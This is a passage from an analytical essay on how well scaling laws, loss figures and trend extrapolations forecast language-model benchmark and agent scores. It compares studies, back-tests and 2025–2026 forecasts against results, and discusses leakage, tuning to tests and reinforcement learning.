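Both methods need some results from the run they are predicting, so OpenAI could not have used either to predict GPT-4's performance before training began. A forecast made that early has to rely on smaller models, which may score close to zero on a hard test.

The open Delphi models are a good test of whether training compute predicts benchmark scores, because Marin trained them all with the same recipe, using between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Marin registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance and came within 0.2%, according to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, although that largest model used 300 times as much compute as the models the forecast was based on. Benchmark scores were harder to predict. Below about 10^21 FLOP, they stayed near chance even while the probabilities the models gave to correct answers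 improved smoothly. To forecast scores, Marin had to use other developers' models to estimate how scores depend on those probabilities.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead made the test easier until the small models could score on it. They did this by giving hints, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. They increased the hints in small steps and found that scores rose smoothly. More help had much the same effect as more compute. Leaving aside a minimum for very weak models, their law is

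score = B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the strength of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. B is the lowest score on the curve and A is the highest. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts hint strength into an equivalent increase in C. If it is 10, revealing another tenth of the solution helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so a model that sees three tenths of the solution should do about as well as an unaided model with 1,000 times the compute. The researchers fit the law to the small models' scores at every hint level, then set H to zero to predict a large model's score on the original test.

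For their best forecast, they used a different kind of hint. At each token, they combined the small model's predictions with those of a stronger model that was given the solution. Using only Delphi models with up to 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within three points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added models with up to 10^22 FLOP. No model below 10^22 FLOP scored more than about 2% without help, so a forecast of no change from the small models' scores would have been about 24 points too low.

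The result holds up fairly well with other choices of data. Across nine sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. But this accuracy required several runs with different random seeds at most of the compute levels. With one run at each level, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also used the simpler hints to test four families of post-trained models on AIME, an American maths contest, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on AIME. The model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by three points. The median error across all their tests, including GSM8K, was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

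The 21-point figure exaggerates how poorly ordinary scaling laws predict in general. For the main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues chose combinations of models and tests in which some models scored zero and others did not, where an ordinary curve has the least information to fit. They also knew the large models' scores already, so their forecasts were back-tests. The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, which may be hard to get for tests at the limit of what people can solve.

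### Distance from the frontier

The studies by Lourie's and Schaeffer's teams analysed known results and didn't extrapolate to larger models. The others compare as follows:

| Study | Largest model predicted | Compute relative to the data used | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 12 billion parameters | up to 5 times, within a run | 2.0 points over 66 tasks |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks |
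| Patel and colleagues | 7 billion | 18 times, within one run | 2.4 points over ten benchmarks |
| Marin | 25 billion | 300 times | 0.2% of the loss |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | 25 billion | 1,000 times | 3 points on GSM8K |

None of these models is close to the frontier. The largest Delphi model used about a third of GPT-3's training compute, and GPT-4 probably used about 200 times as much as that Delphi model. The LessWrong post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates the training compute of a leading 2026 model at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If this outsider's estimate is roughly right, going from the largest Delphi model to the frontier means extrapolating by a further factor of 13,000 in compute.

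A frontier developer can avoid most of that distance by fitting a law to its own larger runs, but it would still have to check that the law holds for the kind of model it builds. Krajewski and colleagues tested only dense models straight after pretraining, and they expect that later training could change the relationship between compute and scores.

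## Predicting new models from the scores of public ones

Most outsiders can't afford to train a family of models just to forecast the next one, but they can use models that developers have already trained. By 2024 there were hundreds of open models, and many had scores on the same benchmarks. Forecasting from these models is difficult because their developers used different training recipes, so the same amount of compute could produce a much better model at one company than at another.

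### From many benchmarks to a few abilities

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) deals with this by measuring ability from test scores instead of compute. It uses the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. Each family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes.

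Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the weighted sums of the scores that best capture the differences between models. One such sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together for about 97%. The main one gives every test a positive weight, and they call it general capability. The other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming. (The Epoch Capabilities Index also condenses many benchmarks into one number.)

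Within a family, general capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν. The line explained more than 90% of the variation in every family the paper shows, but the slopes differed widely. The published weights and slopes imply that gaining 10 points on all eight tests requires multiplying compute by about 3 in Meta's Llama-2 family and by about 100 in OPT, an older Meta family. A single curve relating compute to scores in both families would therefore fit neither well.

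The last step is a sigmoid from the three abilities to the score on a target task:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

These constants are the same for every family, so researchers can use any model with published scores to help fit the curve, even if its developer never disclosed the training compute.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included four from Wei and colleagues' collection of emergent abilities. The table gives the typical errors in points on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

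| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

For the two arithmetic tasks, the compute limit was cut to a quarter, because otherwise too many of the models in the fit would have had near-perfect scores. GSM8K was also removed from the inputs, because scores on its maths problems might directly reveal how well a model does arithmetic.

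The comparison with compute is somewhat lopsided because the compute law used one number for each large model, while the observational law used that model's actual scores on seven or eight other tests. The results show that scores on ordinary tasks can predict scores on a supposedly unpredictable one, but a forecaster could make that prediction only after someone had trained the large model and run the other tests.

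The same limit applies to the predictions Ruan and colleagues preregistered. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and judged the predictions accurate. But they had fixed only the relationship between test scores in advance, so the predictions still required the new models' benchmark scores as input.

### GPT-4 as an agent

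An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. Ruan and colleagues tried to predict how well models perform as agents on two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They could not split the models by compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed how much their models used, so they held out the top 10% of models on each collection. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

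The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. According to Ruan and colleagues, the held-out models scored more than ten points higher than those used in the fit, so a forecast of no change would have been clearly less accurate. But the test covers only three results from two models, and the method again used GPT-4's scores on seven ordinary benchmarks. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had the largest weight for both AgentBench and AgentBoard, which suggests that much of what these agent tests measured in 2023 was programming.

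They also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, would improve the GSM8K scores of larger models. Curves fitted to weaker models again predicted the results of stronger ones well. In this experiment, 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly as good a prediction as all 47, so the method needs little enough compute for a small research group to use.

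### The best score a compute budget can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, went back to using compute as the input. Many developers post-train the same base model, with very uneven results, so they predicted the score one can reasonably expect from a base model trained with a given amount of compute if the post-training is good, rather than a typical score.

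They estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of post-trained models at a given level of compute exceed. They preferred this to the maximum because a few odd results could distort the maximum. They fitted a sigmoid curve in the logarithm of compute, penalising a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models remain above it.

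Zhang and colleagues used data on about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025, and tested 2,400 more themselves. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 (hard competition maths) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science).

To test whether the curves held over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: one ending in June 2024 and the three quarters after it. They fitted a curve to each period and counted how many of the next period's models scored at or below it. The share was within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six tests: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and the reasoning tests BBH and MUSR. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many newer models beat the earliest curve.

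An error of two points here refers to the share of models above the curve and does not measure how far above it they scored. It is also less impressive beside the baseline, a single ceiling for all models whatever their compute, which missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. On the penalty used for fitting, which does take distance into account, the sigmoid was about 21% better than the single ceiling. Accounting for compute helped, but these figures hardly support describing the link on the stable tests as "nearly deterministic". Zhang and colleagues also checked each curve only within the range of compute it had been fitted to, so they tested whether the curves would last for a few months, not whether they extend to larger models.

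The 2,400 additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, allow a longer check. The old curves still lay above the best new scores on most tests. The main exceptions were again in maths, mostly among models with the most compute. In a separate analysis that held model size fixed at 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models in the data.

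MMLU-Pro was one of the stable tests, so stability from one quarter to the next doesn't imply stability over several years. Part of the rise in MMLU-Pro scores probably comes from longer training, which can greatly increase the compute used for a model of the same size. The rise in maths scores is harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already near the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where post-training makes more difference. A curve based on pretraining compute doesn't account for improvements in post-training.

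They also repeated the principal component analysis on their own data. The top three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the general one rose clearly with compute. This fits Finnveden's extrapolations and the controlled experiments, where compute predicted average performance better than it predicted particular strengths.

### From a release date to an agent's score

Ruan's method needs a new model's test scores, and Zhang's needs its training compute. Outsiders usually have neither before a release. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts from a release date, which anyone can choose in advance.

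They first took each model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and fitted a straight line to the ratings of frontier models over time. A model counted as frontier if no earlier model had a higher rating. They then fitted a sigmoid from Elo ratings to scores on a benchmark, using all the models they had. To forecast a score for January 2026, they read the expected rating off the line and converted it with the sigmoid.

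This was one of six methods they compared. Each method predicted the benchmark score from either release date or training compute, either directly or through a measure of general ability, which was either the Elo rating or Ruan's general capability component.

The back-test used 38 open models and six benchmarks, the same six that Zhang and colleagues later used. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and split them into four groups. They tested each method by fitting it to all the earlier groups and predicting the next one, starting with the second. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

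| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through general capability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute did when forecasts used a measure of ability as an intermediate step. This makes sense because later models usually benefit from better algorithms as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings as that measure for their actual forecasts, although this method came second, because nearly every frontier model had a rating and many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the other measure.

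None of the six methods is a naive baseline, such as a forecast of no change. In the published data, the best scores on the six tests rose by an average of 21 points between August 2023 and September 2024. The back-test predicted only a few months ahead, in some cases only two, so a forecast of no change might well have had a similar error. The back-test is better evidence for choosing among the six methods than for trusting any of them a year ahead.

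### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from Python projects, and Cybench has 40 hacking challenges from competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1.

An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it. With a simple setup (a command line, Python and a file editor), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent built on it solved 62%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a low forecast, fitted only to 17 models in their simple setup, and a high forecast that included the best results on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench they made only one forecast, using scores from the evaluation group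 METR, which had not put much effort into tuning its agents.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. The table compares them with the high forecasts or, for RE-Bench, with the single forecast. The last column uses the best score around the start of 2025 as the no-change forecast.

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Forecast for January 2026 | End of 2025 | Share of the no-change error removed |
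|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% | 34% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 23% |

The method beat the no-change forecast on all three, but its errors were large. It was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench, and it foresaw less than a quarter of the gain on RE-Bench. The starting point matters here as it did for McAleese. The 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified belongs to OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced but not released. Measured from the 62% of the best public agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the forecast removed 67% of the error. (The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, since it covers only five of the seven problems.)

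The median answers in a survey of forecasters were about as accurate on SWE-bench Verified (88%) and Cybench (62%), but much better on RE-Bench (1.1).

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54%. The nearest published comparison is Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which runs models through one agent program on a small subset of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 72% of the subset, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the month of the forecast, solved 54%. HAL used a different agent program from Pimpale's, so the 18-point gap is approximate, but the forecast was almost certainly too low.

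Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would pass certain marks, and later results allow a check on those dates.

| Mark | Forecast date (95% range) | Reached by |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, best agents | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, simple setup | January 2028 | September 2026 |
| Cybench 90%, best agents | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | April 2026 |
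| RE-Bench score of 1 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | end of 2025 |

The April results come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran. The September result is from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which lists Claude Opus 5 at 97%. Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that the SWE-bench team uses to compare models on equal terms.

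The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified thus looked too optimistic in January and almost exactly right by April. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, then jumped by 13 points with a single model. A smooth trend can match the average pace of progress and still be far off on a particular date. Models reached the other three marks at least eight months earlier than forecast. Two of the forecasts came with 95% ranges that contained the result, but the range for RE-Bench was nearly eight years wide, so the result was unlikely to fall outside it.

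### Computing longer at answer time

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because almost all of their data came from models that had improved through more or better pretraining. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Only two of the 17 agent models in the study, o1 and o1-mini, worked this way, and the method has no term for computation at answer time.

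The direction of most of the errors fits the warning. RE-Bench also provides some direct evidence, since more time can change a model's result there considerably. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) quotes METR's finding that o4-mini, a small reasoning model, beat the median human expert across five of the problems when given 32 hours in total. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a similar bias in a very different method, in which AI judges estimate models' ability by comparing their written answers to old tests. Judges that predated reasoning models underestimated the newer models.

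This doesn't prove that answer-time computation caused the misses. Better agent software and training aimed at programming and security tasks would also have raised scores. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified in January also shows that the warning couldn't be used to predict the size, or even the direction, of the error on a particular test.

### Unrepresentative models, leaked answers and tuning

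Public models are not a random sample of the models developers could build, because developers release the ones that turned out well. Many are also variants of a few popular base models, so the 5,000 leaderboard models in Zhang's data provide far less information about compute than 5,000 independently developed models would. Zhang and colleagues say that their curves describe only the models they observed, and that a new kind of recipe could produce higher scores with the same compute. Pimpale's back-test has a related weakness, because it used open models on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following, whereas the forecasts were for mostly closed models working as agents.

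Benchmark questions and answers are often public, and developers train on large parts of the internet, so a model's training data may include some of the questions used to test it. If it does, the model's score overstates its ability, and Ruan's method would predict too high a score on any new task that hasn't leaked. Ruan and colleagues list this problem among the effects they did not account for.

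Zhang and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing scores on two maths tests. The AIME questions for 2025 came out that February, so only models released later could have trained on them. If many had, the later models should do better on AIME than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would suggest. The 90 models showed a small difference in that direction, but it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.15). The comparison can't detect leaked questions from MATH-500 itself, which all the models could have seen. That matters because the ceiling rose fastest on MATH Level 5, which draws on the same collection of problems as MATH-500.

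The evidence of leakage is much stronger for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. Engineers also reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that require a function name that the task doesn't mention. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

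That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were impossible, no score could go much above 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only about 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Either many of them were fairer than the reviewers thought, or the model knew or guessed what the hidden tests required. Epoch AI cites other estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. Anthropic screened Mythos Preview's answers for memorisation and, according to a page of notes titled *SWE-bench*, concluded that leakage does not explain the model's improvement.

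Therefore, even if Pimpale's forecast predicted the score correctly, it may not have predicted ability correctly. If leakage grows steadily, a trend line will include it and may forecast the next score quite well.

Developers also tune their models for the tests that customers and journalists watch. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Ruan's and Pimpale's methods both rely on the link between general ability and the score on a particular test, and this tuning weakens that link. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, a version of GPT-4o and one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same Elo rating (1285 and 1284), but GPT-4o solved 21% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude 33%. A forecast based on the rating would have given them almost the same score. We can't tell from the data whether Claude's lead came from tuning for the test or from being better at programming.

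Switching to a newer test removes the difficulty only briefly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the pass rate of frontier models on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

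## Reasoning training and the weaker link between loss and performance

McAleese and Finnveden assumed that models with the same loss would do about equally well on tests. That was a fair approximation for the models they used, whose ability came nearly all from pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that can raise scores considerably without changing the pretraining loss.

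### How scores rise while the loss stays the same

In RL for reasoning, a model writes its own solutions to problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before RL begins, so RL can't affect it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the team behind the 2020 scaling law, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

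Suppose a base model can approach a certain kind of maths problem in several ways, only one of which works, and it picks that one in 20% of its attempts. If RL raises the share to 80%, the model's score on these problems rises from 20% to 80%, even though it may have learned no new mathematics.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found signs that much of the effect of reinforcement learning is to make a model favour strategies it already had. They trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems, then compared its answers to 240 questions with the base model's. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from the base model's 3.24. About an eighth of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though the base model might have found it with more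 attempts.

Loss on ordinary text also doesn't capture any benefit reasoning models get from working through a problem before answering, because it measures how well a model predicts each token without reasoning first.

RL can take much less compute than pretraining, so counting it as extra training compute doesn't solve the problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. If DeepSeek had used that compute for more pretraining, the Chinchilla law would predict a drop of about 0.6% in the reducible part of the loss, which would hardly show up in any test score.

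### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. He wanted developers to agree on limits tied to this loss, and he also argued that it was the best single guide to what models can do.

| Model | Loss | Equally likely tokens | What Pachocki links to this level |
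|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.1 | solving open problems in mathematics |

The third column gives the perplexity of Pachocki's title, *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Pachocki argues that benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. The tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy for GPT-4, and most modern tests would be uninformative about GPT-2. Loss has remained informative, and lowering it has continued to make models better in general. He thinks reasoning training mostly brings out abilities that models already gained in pretraining.

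He admits that the abilities at each level were not clear in advance, so the right-hand column of the table was matched to the losses afterward. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Even a perfect forecast of that loss would not have predicted those results.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the lower loss by itself explains the jump in mathematics. Ability is clearly correlated with loss, but also with nearly everything else that improves over time. The published account doesn't separate the effect of the better base model from that of any improvement in later training.

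Pachocki's one forecast is that further transformative abilities should appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This would be hard to prove wrong, because he says he doesn't know what the abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

He lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't capture advances made outside pretraining, most notably in reasoning. And nobody knows how low it can go.

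The unknown floor matters for prediction because it determines what share of the remaining removable loss an improvement eliminates. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in ability. If so, a straight line from loss to scores would underestimate scores near the floor.

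### A break in the loss trend

Loss did not follow a steady trend over time either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line from February to November 2026 would have expected loss to fall by 0.017, but on the second line it fell by 0.117.

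Much of the earlier decline came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Tracking only the loss would have missed most of that progress.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. OpenAI may therefore have expected it from its own smaller runs, even though it couldn't have been predicted from the dates of earlier models. Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they extend the recent trend or the earlier one. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. OpenAI would get from there to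 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, but would need nearly a year and a half at the earlier pace.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and a comparison between loss and test performance. He measured performance with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, and 机器之心 gives the same figures and adds those for GPT-6.2 Astra.

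The fourth column below is an illustrative calculation. It extends a straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Forecast from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | used to draw it |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | used to draw it |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 128 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | 178 |

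The line's prediction for o3 is 21 points too low. A forecast of no change from GPT-4o would have been 22 points too low, so using o3's loss reduces the error by only about 3%. A forecast that o3 would match o1 would have been off by only 6.5 points. To reach 149 on this line, a model would need a loss of about 0.842, which would have taken nearly three more years of pretraining progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026.

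GPT-6.2 Astra is within two points of the line, which looks like a success for loss but probably isn't. Astra is a reasoning model too, and if it had kept o3's 21-point lead over the line, it would have scored about 199. From o3 to Astra, the line rises by 50 points and the actual score rose by 27. It seems that the line leaves out the benefit of RL and exaggerates the benefit of lower loss, and that the two errors happen to cancel at this point. (Two models are in any case too few to fix a slope.)

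Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Someone forecasting their scores from loss alone would have expected no change.

According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit. A forecaster could then predict that o3 would score at least about 128, which is true but not very useful. Kaplan's conclusion is also a reason to expect forecasts based on pretraining to be too low whenever post-training improves. Pimpale and colleagues had given much the same warning about their own forecasts.

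### A closer link over a few months

Kaplan writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The figures for Anthropic's recent models, which 机器之心 took from his charts, suggest that loss can be quite informative over a short period.

| Anthropic model (2026) | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
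| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In a new back-test on these numbers, a straight line fitted to the first six models does fairly well. It predicts 184.8 for the November model, which is 1.5 points too low, while a no-change forecast from the September internal model misses by 4.5 points. But as with McAleese's forecast, a simple rule that ignores loss does about as well. It assumes that the next internal model will gain as much as the last one did, and predicts 187.8, which is 1.5 points too high.

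The same line fails on older models. At a loss of 0.279, it predicts a score of 157, 16 to 27 points more than the three Sonnets scored. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's post-training improved a great deal between early 2025 and mid-2026 and changed less within the second half of 2026, though the relationship might also be curved. A forecaster could use such a line for the next model or two before having to refit it.

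### Different texts and tokenizers

Anthropic's losses of 0.2 to 0.3 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.7 to 1.0, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Even on identical text, losses per token depend on how the model splits the text up. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one splits it into 250 tokens, its loss is 225/250 = 0.90. If the other uses 225 tokens, its loss is 1.00. The difference of 0.10 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better than the other. Dividing by the length of the text instead gives a fairer measure:

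bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Both models then get 0.325. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, as suggesting this measure for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's because both used the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. MAI-2 had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

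Comparisons within one company can also go wrong. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into fewer tokens, the figures understate GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test text is fairly small.

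A developer can even make the loss worse without making the model noticeably less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme case, a model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Less extreme changes can have a milder effect. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's examples, which include training towards a different objective and slowing learning differently at the end of pretraining. If the loss shifts after such a change, a forecaster can't assume that scores will too.

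### Less training compute than outsiders assumed

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some outsiders have greatly overestimated the compute used to train its models. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The LessWrong estimate of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading model of that year is at least 13 times what those models used.

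A limit of 10^26 FLOP is just under five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Under the original Chinchilla law, five times the compute would reduce the reducible loss by only about a fifth, given a fixed training recipe and the best split between parameters and text. Anthropic credits much of its recent progress to better algorithms. McAleese assumed that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advance, but that assumption would clearly be wrong for the models of 2026.

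### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If RL itself followed a predictable curve, a forecaster could add its effect to that of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, a team led from Meta and several universities, looked for such a curve in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on maths problems, set 1,000 problems aside, and recorded how often the model solved those as training continued. Their formula is a sigmoid:

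R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented run with R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, M = 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the pass rate is 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 12,000 and 56% after 36,000. The first tripling of compute adds 10 percentage points, and the second adds only 6.

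In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The later results closely followed both predictions. They excluded about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run from the fit, where the curve was unstable.

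These are short extrapolations, by factors of two and 2.8, and they come late in the runs, when improvement has usually slowed. In the invented example, the pass rate rises from 57.0% after 50,000 hours to 58.5% after 100,000. A no-change forecast would be off by only 1.5 points, so a close match with the curve would be weak evidence that the curve predicts well. Khatri and colleagues don't report how accurate a no-change forecast would have been in their runs.

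Their comparison of recipes is more informative. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings and ended up worse, and the fitted curves could show this before a run ended. But the ceilings also depended on details that outsiders would not know. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and no one could have predicted that gain from the amount of RL compute alone.

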